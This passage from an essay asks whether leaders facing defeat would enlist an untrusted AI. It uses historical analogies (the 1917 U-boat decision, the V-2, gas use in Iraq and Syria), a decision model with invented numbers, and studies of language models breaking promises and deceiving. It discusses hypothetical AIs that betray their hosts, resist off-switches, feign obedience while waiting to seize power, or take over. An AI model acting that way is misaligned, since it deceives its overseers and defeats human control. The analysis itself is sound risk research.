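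The timing also complicates the gambling-for-resurrection account. In August 1916, when Romania's attack made Germany's position look worst, Hindenburg and Ludendorff put the submarine campaign off. They asked for it after Romania's defeat, when they felt strong enough to cope with new enemies. They were pessimistic about the long run but needed some short-term security, because a gamble that takes five months to work is useless to a government that may collapse in two.

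Other historians emphasize wishful calculation. The economic historian Avner Offer, who studied the war's food supply, stresses how badly the German planners misjudged Britain's ability to feed itself. Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* (2000), lists the misconceptions that let Britain survive even though the U-boats met their target. He describes Holtzendorff's advisers as a small army of experts who seemed to represent Germany's leading men in finance, trade, farming and industry. But the parliamentary committee found that the main author was a Heidelberg professor of no great standing on world trade, that most of the experts already supported the campaign, and that nobody had consulted the shipping industry. Officials who knew the United States gave detailed warnings, but these reached only a small circle.

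However, warnings did reach the men who decided. Helfferich's objections went to headquarters, and Bethmann told the Kaiser in person that success was unproven. If a gamble means that a leader heard a realistic estimate and went ahead anyway, this was closer to a gamble than to a mistake. But the navy, whose job was to know about submarines, had also promised the generals success. Ludendorff seems to have known that the campaign was a long shot, and Bethmann certainly thought it was. Many naval officers and members of the Reichstag probably believed the navy's forecast, and they made it much harder for Bethmann to refuse.

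### The nation or the old order?

Goemans and Fey argue that Germany's leaders were trying to preserve the ruling class. The Socialists had become the largest party in the Reichstag before the war, and the landowners, industrialists and officials who ran the country would not share power with them. They instead wanted land for German settlers and money from Belgium, to reward the population for its sacrifices and prevent the revolution they feared. British leaders could reward their population with the vote. During the war they prepared a law, passed in 1918, that more than doubled the electorate.

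But a government with no fear of revolution might have made the same decision. The army was outnumbered, and the British blockade was starving civilians. Herwig cites a German Health Office estimate of 730,000 deaths from the blockade by the end of the war. People well outside the old elite also demanded the campaign, as the Centre Party's declaration shows. National defeat and the fall of the old order were likely to come together, so the documents cannot show which of the two Germany's leaders feared more.

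Bethmann fits the survival model badly, because his own generals threatened his hold on office when he opposed the gamble. He later wrote that he stayed because his resignation would not have stopped the campaign and would have divided the country and alarmed its allies. That explanation is convenient, but he had considered resigning, and the generals asked the Kaiser to replace him the day after he dropped his opposition.

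### Expert numbers and a last resort

Holtzendorff's calculation was useful to the generals whether or not it was right, because it turned an argument about desperation into one about tonnage, on which the navy was the authority. Neither side could prove its case, so the side with a plan had the advantage, and Bethmann had to produce an alternative or give in. The deadline added to the pressure on him. Helfferich had proposed waiting a few weeks, because Britain's grain stocks were shrinking anyway, but Holtzendorff insisted that a later start would miss the harvest. In March, revolution broke out in Russia, one of Germany's main enemies. Ludendorff later hinted that he would have voted differently in January if Bethmann had been able to offer the prospect of such a collapse.

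Enlisting an untrusted AI differs from the submarine decision in two ways. First, submarines had no aims of their own. German planners had to predict how the British, the Americans and the neutrals would behave, but not whether the U-boats would turn on Germany once they had beaten the Royal Navy. A leader who enlists an untrusted AI also has to predict whether it will turn on him. Second, if the AI helped to prepare that forecast, he could not fully trust it.

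The worst outcome was also an ordinary defeat, in which Germany lost territory and its monarchy but remained a state. The Kaiser lived out his life in exile in the Netherlands, and Germans elected Hindenburg president in 1925. When Hindenburg said that things could not get worse, he was comparing one kind of lost war with another. His willingness to risk a heavier defeat is weak evidence of whether he would have risked handing his country to something that neither side could control.

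## Why enlisting an untrusted AI can look rational to a leader facing ruin

In Goemans and Fey's model, the worst outcome for a losing leader is total defeat. Enlisting an untrusted AI adds a worse possible outcome, betrayal. Whether the risk is still worth taking depends on how likely betrayal is and how much worse it would be than an ordinary defeat. The model below combines these two factors. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the research literature.

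### The condition for enlisting

Suppose that keeping power is worth 1 to the leader, defeat is worth 0 and betrayal by the AI is worth −k. If k is 1, betrayal is as far below defeat as defeat is below keeping power. Without the AI, the leader survives with probability s. With it, he keeps power with probability w, the AI betrays him with probability c, and otherwise he suffers an ordinary defeat. Carrying on is then worth s and enlisting the AI is worth w − kc, so he gains by enlisting it if

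c < (w − s)/k

Suppose a leader has a 5% chance of survival, which the AI would raise to 25%. If he expects his enemies to execute him, betrayal can hardly leave him worse off, so k might be 0.1. The formula then gives a limit of 2, and since a probability can't exceed 1, he accepts any chance of betrayal. Even if the AI were certain to betray him whenever he did not win, enlisting it would be worth 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175, more than three times the 0.05 he has without it.

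A citizen on the same side may want victory just as much but fear betrayal far more, because a misaligned AI with an army would endanger everyone in the country. With k at 10, the AI is acceptable to this citizen only if the chance of betrayal is below 2%.

Another leader might be equally unconcerned about betrayal but have a 90% chance of surviving without help. The chances of keeping power (w) and of betrayal (c) cannot add up to more than 1, so w is at most 1 − c. Even if the AI always won when it stayed loyal, enlisting it would be worth at most 1 − 1.1c to him, which exceeds 0.9 only if c is below about 9%.

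| Who decides | s | w | k | Accepts a chance of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing leader who expects execution | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1 | of any size |
| Losing leader who could retire after defeat | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | below 20% |
| Citizen on the losing side | 0.05 | 0.25 | 10 | below 2% |
| Secure leader | 0.9 | 1 − c at most | 0.1 | below about 9% |

A leader whose enemies will kill him if he loses the war has much less to lose by gambling on an untrusted AI than one who could retire safely. A believable offer of exile would therefore make a threatened leader more careful about the AI.

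The secure leader is cautious only because the AI can add at most 10 percentage points to his chance of survival. If he believed it had a 5% chance of betraying him and would otherwise certainly win for him, he would enlist it too.

### Falling behind in a laboratory race

The model assumes that people weigh these chances and act on the result. No experiment has put leaders facing ruin in this position, but one has tested whether people take more risks when they fall behind in a technological race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who played in 172 pairs.

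Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the opponent did. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player further ahead won a £2 prize, or the two shared it if they were level. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

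Fernández Domingos and Han announced two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk and those facing 60% both chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and players who took bigger gambles in a separate test were no more likely to choose Unsafe. Players facing a 10% maximum risk, a group they added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

The result in the title comes from an unplanned follow-up analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and lost it when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect reversed, with each step behind lowering the odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 16%. The opponent's behaviour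 was a much better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

The rules also exposed only winners to setbacks, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more in every round. This is like setting k at zero. Even under these rules, the effect of falling behind was weak and depended on what had happened in the round before, so the title overstates the result. The players were competing for a couple of pounds, and none of them had to trust a partner who might turn on them. The experiment is at most weak evidence that losing makes people reckless. Its clearest finding, that people copy a rival's risky choice, fits formal models of races between states better than it fits a theory about desperate leaders.

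### Family, nation and legacy

Few leaders care only about their own survival, and a moderate concern for other people can reverse the decision. If the losing leader in the first row of the table thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI will betray him, he refuses when k is above 0.4, so betrayal need only be somewhat worse for him than defeat. If he puts the chance at 20%, he refuses when k is above 1. A ruler who has already sent his family and money abroad may be more careful than one who expects to die with his family, because an uncontrolled AI might take things from him that an ordinary defeat would not.

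However, k measures how much worse betrayal is than defeat, so it may be small for a leader who believes defeat will also destroy the people he cares about. If he thinks the enemy will massacre his ethnic group or abolish his country, concern for his people gives him a reason to gamble. Leaders can also exaggerate these dangers to justify a risk they want to take for their own sake. When Hindenburg said that things could not get worse, he was in effect claiming that k was close to zero for all of Germany.

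Concern for his reputation could push a leader toward enlisting the AI or away from it. If he expects history to blame him for losing the war, he may prefer a long shot to surrender. But he may also fear being remembered for handing the country to a machine. We can't determine by reasoning alone which fear would be stronger, so the model establishes a motive to enlist the AI only for a leader who cares about little beyond his own survival.

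### Guessing the chance of betrayal

The model also assumes the leader knows the chance of betrayal, but in practice nobody could give him a reliable figure. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, lists reasons why the outcome of a conflict between humans and AI would be unusually hard to predict. Scores on standard tests don't translate into odds of victory. Researchers have little insight into how AI systems reach their decisions, and systems that behave predictably in testing can do surprising things in new settings. There are also no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. The same problems would make it hard for a leader to estimate whether the AI would stay loyal.

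Experiments with language models give some idea of how badly a leader might misjudge an untrusted AI. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had publicly announced a move in a simple game, such as how many fish they would take from a shared lake, and then let them choose their real move. On average the models broke the announced promise in 56.6% of cases, with individual models ranging from 29% to 68%. The researchers had assigned the announcements and instructed the models to maximise their own payout, so a model that broke its promise was partly doing what they had asked, and these figures do not measure disloyalty in a war.

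For a leader, how much a model's honesty varies between situations matters more than its average. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models played six games over ten rounds, and the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had planned more than 90% of their broken promises in private before they announced anything. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) is closer to a military alliance, because its language models played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can break them freely. They most often broke promises to support an ally or join an attack. Each model played only eight games, and a model that breaks promises in a game where this is normal may behave differently elsewhere.

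A cautious leader might start by giving the AI a small job, such as sorting intelligence reports, and enlist it fully only if it performs well. This would catch an AI that is careless or openly disobedient, but would be much less likely to catch one that is waiting for a better opportunity. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay on bargaining with misaligned AI, describes an imaginary model that wants power but knows it is too weak to take it, so most of the time it does what the company asks. If the leader's AI were like this, he would learn little from its good behaviour on small jobs about how it would behave once it controlled his air defences.

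Yet uncertainty about the chance of betrayal deters the citizen much more than the leader. The citizen needs good evidence that the chance is below 2%, and nobody can provide it. The leader who expects execution would accept any chance of betrayal if he believes the AI gives him a 25% chance of keeping power. He needs good evidence only about his chance of keeping power, which is also hard to estimate.

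### Betrayal before victory

An ally who changes sides before the battle is no use, however little the leader minds being betrayed. The model includes this in w, the chance that he keeps power, but it is easier to see if we separate the two. Suppose that an AI that stayed loyal would give him a chance h of winning, and that it has a chance b of betraying him before the war is decided. Enlisting it is then worth (1 − b)h − bk, so he gains by enlisting it if

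b < (h − s)/(h + k)

With s = 0.05 and k = 0.1 as before, an AI that would give the leader an even chance of winning is worth enlisting if the chance of early betrayal is below 75%. If the AI would raise his chance of winning only to 10%, the limit is 25%. The objection is therefore strong against an AI that offers modest help and much weaker against one that could greatly improve his chance of winning.

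Betrayal after victory would deter the leader less. If he expects to die within weeks, two more years in power followed by betrayal may be better for him than defeat, so k would be negative. For everyone else, late betrayal could be worse than early betrayal, because by then the AI has helped defeat the only human force that might have stopped it.

Whether the AI stays loyal or betrays its host depends on what it wants. An AI that needs its host's computers and soldiers has a reason to stay loyal while the host still has strong enemies. But a losing side is a poor long-term partner, and the enemy may be able to offer more. Redwood Research compares a misaligned AI that helps a more powerful successor to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will reward him. It notes that this has had mixed results for the traitors. An AI serving a besieged government could literally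 face this choice, although a winning side with good AI systems of its own might see no need to offer it anything.

### Other gambles

The leader would also compare the AI with his other long shots, such as an offensive, a new weapon or foreign troops, so s in the formula should stand for his best option without the AI. If a desperate offensive would give him a 10% chance of survival, the AI adds 15 percentage points rather than 20. The citizen's limit drops from 2% to 1.5%, while the leader who expects execution still accepts any chance of betrayal. If another gamble would also give him 25%, the AI adds nothing, and even that leader should refuse it. A leader who hardly minds betrayal would therefore decide almost entirely on whether the AI gives him better odds than his next-best gamble.

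Many losing leaders have other options that they understand much better, which seriously limits the claim that they would be the first to enlist untrusted AI. Connecting an AI system to weapons and communications could also take months, and a government that may fall in weeks needs something faster. But a leader does not always have to choose between AI and the other options. An AI could plan an offensive or help to run a new weapon, so he might enlist it gradually without ever treating it as a separate gamble.

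### Promises that neither side can trust

So far, we have assumed that the AI turns on the leader with some probability. If it is capable enough to have plans of its own, the two may have to bargain, and each has reasons to doubt the other's promises.

Goldstein analyses this with a standard model of bargaining between enemies. If two sides each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Both would do better with any division that gives each side more than 0.4. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if one expects the other to break the agreement later.

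He argues that humans and AI would have trouble with both, and especially with trust, because the AI's power is likely to grow. An AI that accepts a small share today could demand a larger one once it is stronger, and the humans know this when they make the agreement. The problem is worse when the agreement itself shifts power, as when two countries bargain over high ground that would give either an advantage in the next war.

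Enlisting an AI is an agreement of this kind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI confined to a data centre would have a 5% chance of winning a fight with the leader who controls it, and that a fight would destroy 20% of what is at stake. Fighting is worth only 0.04 to the AI, so it might agree to help in return for a tenth of the power after victory. Once it runs the army's communications and drones, its chance of winning might be 60%. Fighting would then be worth 0.48 to it, so it would no longer have any reason to settle for a tenth. The leader could then expect 0.32 from a fight and at most 0.52 from a new agreement.

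For a secure leader who has 0.9 today, this is a good reason never to begin. But a leader with a 5% chance of survival could gain even if he expects the AI to break the agreement. If it gives him an even chance of defeating his human enemies, and he then gets 0.32 from the fight with the AI, the gamble is worth 0.16 to him. Goldstein treats humanity as a single party to the bargain, so his analysis does not cover a human faction that would gain from a bargain bad for everyone else.

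If the AI can predict that the leader plans to switch it off after winning, it has a reason to act first. The leader could keep a reliable off-switch, but Goldstein expects AI systems with goals of their own to resist off-switches, because a system that others can turn off may never achieve its goals.

Redwood Research reaches a similar conclusion about trust in an essay proposing that AI companies pay misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and stop sabotaging safety research. The payment could go to a foundation whose trustees would spend it on the AI's behalf. The proposal is meant for AIs that have little chance of gaining much control over the future by themselves. A more powerful AI that wanted as much control as possible would probably ignore the offer and try to take over, unless the offer was enormous.

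An AI strong enough to win a desperate leader's war may not need anything he can offer, and a weaker one that would accept a deal may not be able to save him. But tipping the balance in a small country's civil war is much easier than taking over the world, so an AI might be able to win the war for him and still have good reasons to make a deal.

Redwood Research's suggestions for making human promises believable include a record of keeping them, money set aside in advance and legal arrangements to enforce payment. A losing regime can offer little of this. Its courts and banks may not exist next year, and it may have broken its promises to its human allies. Even a trustworthy government would struggle to convince an AI, because the people who run it control most of what it sees. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) suggests rules that would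 let AI systems know when a company's offer is sincere. This is hard by default because humans routinely lie to AI systems when testing them.

The AI's promises are no easier to trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* distinguishes what humans can check at once, such as evidence that the AI is misaligned, from what they can check only much later, such as whether it has refrained from taking over. It favours deals that both sides can complete and verify quickly, and in which humans cannot take back what they give the AI. A leader at war could make such a deal. For example, the AI might disable an enemy radar network tonight and tomorrow receive a thousand more processors or permission to copy itself to computers abroad.

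The leader could see whether the radar had failed, and the AI could see whether it had the processors, so neither would need to trust the other for long. But the AI would keep any processors he couldn't take back, even if it later turned against him, so each successful exchange would leave him with less control over it. He most needs the AI not to betray him after the war, and no quick exchange can secure that.

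The leader might avoid bargaining by giving the AI orders, as people do with today's systems, which do not ask for payment. The AI would then have no agreement to break, but he would still be relying on it to follow orders once it had the power to ignore them.

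## Untried weapons in the last years of a war

The German navy's submarines already worked in 1917, and its gamble lay in how it used them. A losing government can also gamble on the technology itself, spending scarce money, labour and materials on an unproven weapon because its proven ones can no longer win. This is the nearest historical parallel to enlisting an untrusted AI, since the leader relies on something nobody has tried in the conditions where he needs it. The parallel is limited, though, because a rocket, like a U-boat, cannot change sides as an AI might.

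Gambling for resurrection is defined partly by motive, so it matters when a government began developing a weapon. If it began while it was winning, fear of defeat may explain why it later spent more on the weapon, but not why it started.

The usual example is Nazi Germany, which sent the first rocket fighter, jet fighter, cruise missile and ballistic missile into action between the spring and autumn of 1944. These were the "wonder weapons" that German propaganda promised. *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* (Neufeld, 2020) argues that they came too early, when jet engines and guidance systems were still too crude to have much effect, and not just too late to save Hitler, as many people still believe. In the view of Neufeld, the standard historian of the German rocket programme, Germany had in any case lost the war in 1941, when Hitler added the Soviet Union and the United States to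 his enemies.

### What the V-2 cost

The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that the German air force aimed at cities. The V-2 was an army rocket that carried about a tonne of explosive up to 270 kilometres and arrived faster than sound, so nobody could shoot it down. Germany launched about 22,000 V-1s and 3,000 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp. In *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, Neufeld puts the cost of the army's rocket programme at about two billion marks, or nearly 700,000 for each rocket launched. The V-2 killed a little over 5,000 Allied soldiers and civilians, fewer than two per rocket. By then British and American bombers could kill several times that many people in one night.

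More people died making the V-2 rocket than were killed by its attacks. After British bombers hit the test centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in August 1943, Hitler ordered production underground. The SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, sent prisoners to enlarge an old mine near Nordhausen. They slept in the tunnels while others blasted rock day and night. By the end of that winter 3,000 had died, and the SS had shipped another 3,000 sick or dying prisoners to other camps. *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor* (Neufeld, 2020) attributes at least 10,000 deaths at Nordhausen to the V-2. Neufeld thinks the programme's other sites could account for up to 10,000 more, but nobody has counted them.

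The V-weapons that Germany built in 1944 and 1945 cost as much as 24,000 fighters, at a time when its factories were making 36,000 aircraft a year. The website Weapons and Warfare attributes this estimate to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's study of what its bombing had achieved. The comparison shows the scale of the waste, but Germany may not have been able to use the extra fighters. In the first five months of 1944 its air force lost about as many fighter pilots as it had at the start of the year, and by the end of the year it was short of fuel. The Survey itself doubted, in its *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), that Germany could have made good use of the 18,000 aircraft that bombing stopped it from building.

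### Which decisions came before defeat

| Date | Decision on the V-2 | The war at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | The army approves the design concept | Peace |
| September 1939 | The army brings the deadline forward from 1943 to 1941 | Germany is conquering Poland |
| November 1939 | Hitler cuts the project's steel by two-thirds | Poland has fallen, ammunition is short |
| August 1941 | Hitler praises the rocket but withholds the order for mass production | He expects to beat the Soviet Union soon |
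| December 1942 | Hitler approves mass production | Soviet armies have surrounded a German army at Stalingrad |
| June 1943 | The rocket gets priority over all other armaments | Germany has lost at Stalingrad and in Tunisia |
| September 1944 | The first V-2s hit Paris and London | Allied armies are nearing Germany |

The army began developing the rocket in peacetime, as artillery with a longer range than any gun. In 1938, four years before the rocket flew, the army ordered a factory for it at Peenemünde, and in 1939 it committed hundreds of millions of marks to the site. Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge, defended the project by claiming, without good intelligence to support it, that other great powers were building rockets too. The first impossible deadlines date from the autumn of 1939, when Germany was winning. After France fell in June 1940, Dornberger and his superiors wanted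 the rocket to rank above every other weapon. They were ambitious officials in a rearming state, protecting their project from rivals, and had no reason to be desperate.

Hitler's decisions fit the theory better. In August 1941 he called the rocket revolutionary, but he would not order mass production until the engineers had made it work. He gave the order in December 1942, after one spectacular flight of 190 kilometres on 3 October. The many failed launches of the following winter made little difference to the programme.

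But between 1941 and 1942 the war had turned against Germany, and the rocket had flown. A leader with no fear of defeat might also have ordered production after a successful test. Neufeld gives weight to the war, because Germany's worsening position and the British bombing of its cities led Hitler to look for weapons of vengeance. I think the threat of defeat probably made Hitler readier to commit scarce resources to a rocket that was not yet reliable, though it did not lead Germany to invent the V-2.

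The jet fighter has a similar history. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the German Air Ministry began developing jet engines in the winter of 1938–39. It approved the Messerschmitt 262 for production in June 1943, but the engine was not ready for mass production until a year later.

The Type XXI submarine is a better test of the theory than the V-2 because Germany began it much closer to defeat. The navy lost more than 40 U-boats in May 1943, and by HistoryNet's account German shipyards could replace only 26 a month. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, told Hitler that U-boats could no longer hide from Allied aircraft with new detection equipment, and proposed a boat that could travel at 18 knots under water. The project also looks less foolish than the V-2, because older submarines could no longer survive in the Atlantic and building more of them was not a safe alternative.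 Jones (2014), in *Innovation for Its Own Sake*, argues that people who deride the Type XXI as a wishful wonder weapon overlook its context, a decision to impose ruthless technocratic priorities on the navy's building programme.

### Winning, bargaining and hope

A government may want an untried weapon because it might win the war or frighten the enemy into offering terms, or because the promise of it keeps people fighting. Only the last of these uses doesn't require the weapon to work.

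Dornberger and Hitler both said that the V-2 could decide the war. They expected terror to break the will of British civilians, which German bombing had failed to do in 1940 and 1941. The planned 5,000 rockets a year would have carried about 5,000 tonnes of explosive, roughly what British and American bombers dropped in two days of 1944. The rocket was also too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a large urban area. A gamble for resurrection needs some chance of success, and it is hard to see that the V-2 had one. An atomic bomb might have changed the outcome, but the Germans did not believe that anyone could build one before the war ended. A regime with little time left had reason to prefer a weapon it could finish, even one that would achieve nothing.

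Hitler may not have understood how poor the odds were. In August 1941 he said that Germany would need hundreds of thousands of rockets a year, and planners quickly found that this would take up the country's entire aircraft industry. They settled on 5,000 without telling him. When he later talked of firing 5,000 at once, nobody contradicted him. The Kaiser in 1917 at least heard Bethmann say that success was unproven. The V-2 looks more like a mistake than a knowing gamble if the test is whether a realistic estimate reached the leader. Army officers contributed to that mistake by overselling the rocket to protect their budget.

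There is little sign of successful bargaining. From January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, which left few terms to discuss. The V-1 alarmed the British government in the summer of 1944, when families fled London, but Neufeld notes that Churchill responded by urging his allies to drop poison gas on German cities. The crisis passed once the British reorganised their anti-aircraft defences and Allied troops overran the launch sites in France.

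The rocket's engineers did get good terms for it. Wernher von Braun, their technical leader, surrendered in May 1945 and went on to build rockets for the United States. The regime had depended on experts whose ambitions could outlast it. In an interview for the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld recounts that the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested von Braun in March 1944 after he and some colleagues had apparently said, while drunk at a party, that Germany would probably lose and that their main task was to build a spaceship.

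Untried weapons were most useful to the Nazi regime as a source of hope. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, began promising them in 1943, when he had little other good news to offer. The promises were most effective before anyone could check them. The V-1 first struck London in June 1944, and its results fell so far short of the propaganda that Germans became disillusioned. Goebbels then waited two months before announcing the V-2.

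Neufeld writes that the rocket gave Hitler an "escapist fantasy of vengeance" as the war went wrong. This need for reassurance is a different motive from the wish to stay in office in Goemans and Fey's model. A leader who wants reassurance has no reason to test a weapon strictly, since a failed test would take the reassurance away.

### What haste did to the weapons

Dornberger later blamed the rocket's late arrival on Hitler's early scepticism, and wrote that Hitler had dreamed no V-2 would ever reach England. Neufeld found in the wartime documents that the struggle over priorities delayed development by a few months, and that most of the delay came from the difficulty of the engineering. Extra money and threats could do little about that. Haste sometimes made matters worse. Engineers had no time to perfect a single large fuel injector, so they gave the engine eighteen small ones as a stopgap,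 and this design went into production. When crews began training launches in Poland in the winter of 1943–44, rockets kept breaking up as they fell back through the atmosphere. If the Peenemünde factory had been ready on time, it would have turned out defective weapons.

The armaments minister Albert Speer promised to have the first Type XXI submarine ready in April 1944 and then to start mass production without trials, according to Weapons and Warfare. Inland factories built the hull in sections, some of them misaligned by as much as 3 centimetres, and the finished boats leaked. Two went on patrol before Germany surrendered, and neither fired a torpedo in combat. The National Interest's *The Strange Tale of Nazi Germany's Super Submarines* reports that one captain, having learned of the ceasefire, made only a practice attack on a British cruiser.

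The aircraft were dangerous to their own pilots. The Messerschmitt 163 rocket fighter used up its fuel in five minutes and had to glide home, and American pilots learned to wait for it near its airfield. The engines of the Messerschmitt 262 needed an overhaul every few flying hours or they would fail catastrophically. The Heinkel 162, a small jet fighter with wooden wings, was officially ordered in September 1944 and first flew in December. Four days later the prototype broke up in the air and killed its test pilot.

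Haste also took resources from other work. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that V-weapon production took little directly from the aircraft factories, but that Hitler's insistence on it at times seriously disrupted their supplies of labour and materials. In 1944 the SS set prisoners to digging a series of underground fighter factories around Nordhausen. Several thousand of the prisoners died, and none of the factories was finished by the end of the war. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* calls such projects "often grotesquely unrealistic", and the men who ordered them suffered almost none of the consequences when they failed.

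### From rockets to software

The German record modestly supports the idea that a regime facing ruin demands less proof that a weapon works. Speer's promise to build submarines without trials is the clearest case, and Hitler's rocket order of December 1942 is a weaker one. The record does not show that a desperate regime will use every weapon it has, since Germany never used its nerve gas against Allied troops.

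The weapons did little harm to Germany's enemies, partly because they took so long to develop and build. Eight years passed between the army's approval of the V-2 concept and the first attack on London, and nearly two between the decision to build the Type XXI and its first patrol. A government that starts such a project when it is already losing will usually be defeated before the project is finished.

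This protection is weaker for AI because others have already done the years of development. A government that can get hold of a finished model can copy it onto its own computers in hours or days. Connecting it to weapons could still take months, but work that needs only computers and a network, such as breaking into enemy systems or planning operations, could start almost at once. A regime could therefore turn to AI within weeks of seeing that it was losing, whereas Hitler could mass-produce the V-2 only because the army had begun developing it in peacetime.

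A leader would also learn less from testing an AI than from testing a submarine or a rocket. The first deep dive reveals a leaking hull, and a bad rocket visibly explodes, but an AI waiting for a chance to betray him would show no such signs.

Finally, a regime can use AI for propaganda, as Goebbels used the wonder weapons. To raise morale or worry the enemy, a besieged government might falsely announce that an AI directs its defences. If officers still made every decision, the announcement would give the AI no power and create no risk of betrayal. It would also be poor evidence that the government had enlisted an AI, so outsiders would need to know what the system was connected to.

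## Chemical weapons: breaking a ban under pressure

Poison gas is risky to use, and it is also banned. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also forbids member states to possess it. Governments may one day forbid each other to enlist AI systems that nobody can check. If only regimes near defeat break such bans, a ban on enlisting untrusted AI would restrain secure governments, and most of the remaining danger would come from losing ones. If secure regimes also break them, a ban would give less protection, and desperation would explain less about why governments break bans.

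### Iraq's war with Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By the summer of 1982 Iran had driven the Iraqi army back and crossed into Iraq, and its leaders demanded the removal of Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler. Iraq's first well-documented gas attacks were against an Iranian offensive in the northern mountains in 1983. More followed when Iran attacked through the southern marshes in 1984 and 1985 and captured the Faw peninsula in 1986. Iran had the larger population and accepted enormous losses, and Iraq used gas to break up its infantry attacks. Through 1986, the timing fits a regime that broke the ban because it feared defeat.

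But Iraq kept using gas after the danger passed. Its use grew as the war went on, according to the Wilson Center's *A New Release from the Saddam Files*. In the spring of 1988 Iraq used gas in its own offensives, including the one that recaptured Faw. It also gassed Kurdish villages during the Anfal campaign of 1987–88, which Anderson (2013) describes as scorched-earth counterinsurgency. Fear of defeat may explain why Iraq started using gas, but not why it used more as its position improved.

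Iraq faced few consequences for breaking the ban. United Nations experts confirmed the use of gas in March 1984, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as the user until 1986. Iran had little ability to threaten retaliation. Researchers still argue about whether it ever used chemical weapons, and the allegations the Wilson Center examines concern only limited use on the battlefield.

### Syria's 336 attacks

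The most detailed record of a government using gas comes from the Syrian civil war. In *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018 and accepted 336. They attribute about 98% of these to Bashar al-Assad's government and the rest to the Islamic State group. About 90% came after August 2013, when a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, nearly led to American air strikes. Assad avoided the strikes by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and giving up his declared stocks. After that his forces mostly used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that inspectors could not take away. By May 2020 the institute had raised its count to 349 of 519 reported attacks.

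Several writers have argued that Assad used gas because he was weak. Shortly after the Ghouta attack, the JCPA, an Israeli think tank, attributed it to "a sense of distress" as rebels advanced near Damascus and in Latakia. An article in Asharq Al-Awsat on the April 2017 sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun pointed to an overstretched army, for which gas was a way to spread terror with few resources.

The attack counts give this some support. At least 43 chlorine attacks came during about three months of fighting over a rebel offensive in Hama in 2014, and 58 more between March and June 2015, when rebels drove the army out of most of Idlib province. About 30% of the government's attacks came in these seven months, a rate of roughly 14 a month, compared with about four a month over the rest of the period. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since Hama and Idlib stand out partly because they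 were peaks, and reporting was poor in the war's first years.

The choice of targets fits the theory less well. Only three of the 58 attacks in Idlib hit places the two sides were still fighting over. In late April rebels surrounded up to 150 government fighters in a hospital near the town of Jisr al-Shoghour, but the chlorine fell on villages five and six settlements behind the front. Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the attacks were collective punishment, meant to make life outside government control so unbearable that civilians would flee or turn against the rebels. Rebel commanders told the researchers that failing to protect civilians hurt the rebellion more than losing battles did. So gas may have helped Assad survive, but as part of a long campaign of terror rather than a gamble to save a collapsing front.

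Assad also used gas while winning. During the government's offensive against Eastern Ghouta in early 2018, first responders counted 19 chlorine attacks among more than 23,000 projectiles. The last, on Douma on 7 April, killed at least 43 people, and the town surrendered the next day. Assad's defenders had claimed that a winning regime had no reason to use gas, and offered this as proof of his innocence. O'Brien and Stein (2018) disputed that claim in *The Military Logic Behind Assad's Use of Chemical Weapons*. Honeyman, Heslop and MacIntyre (2026), in *The Fall of the Syrian Regime*, find that attacks clustered in 2015, the year of the Idlib retreat, but deliberately draw no conclusion about motive.

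### Sudan and Russia

The evidence on Sudan is newer and less certain. The army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023, and lost much of the capital, Khartoum, early in the war. In April 2025 the United States announced that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024, but did not publish its evidence, according to the Washington research organisation C4ADS (2025). That October the broadcaster France 24 reported that the army appeared to have used chlorine in two attacks north of Khartoum, according to Arab News' *Sudan army used chlorine twice in Khartoum area attacks in 2024* (2025).

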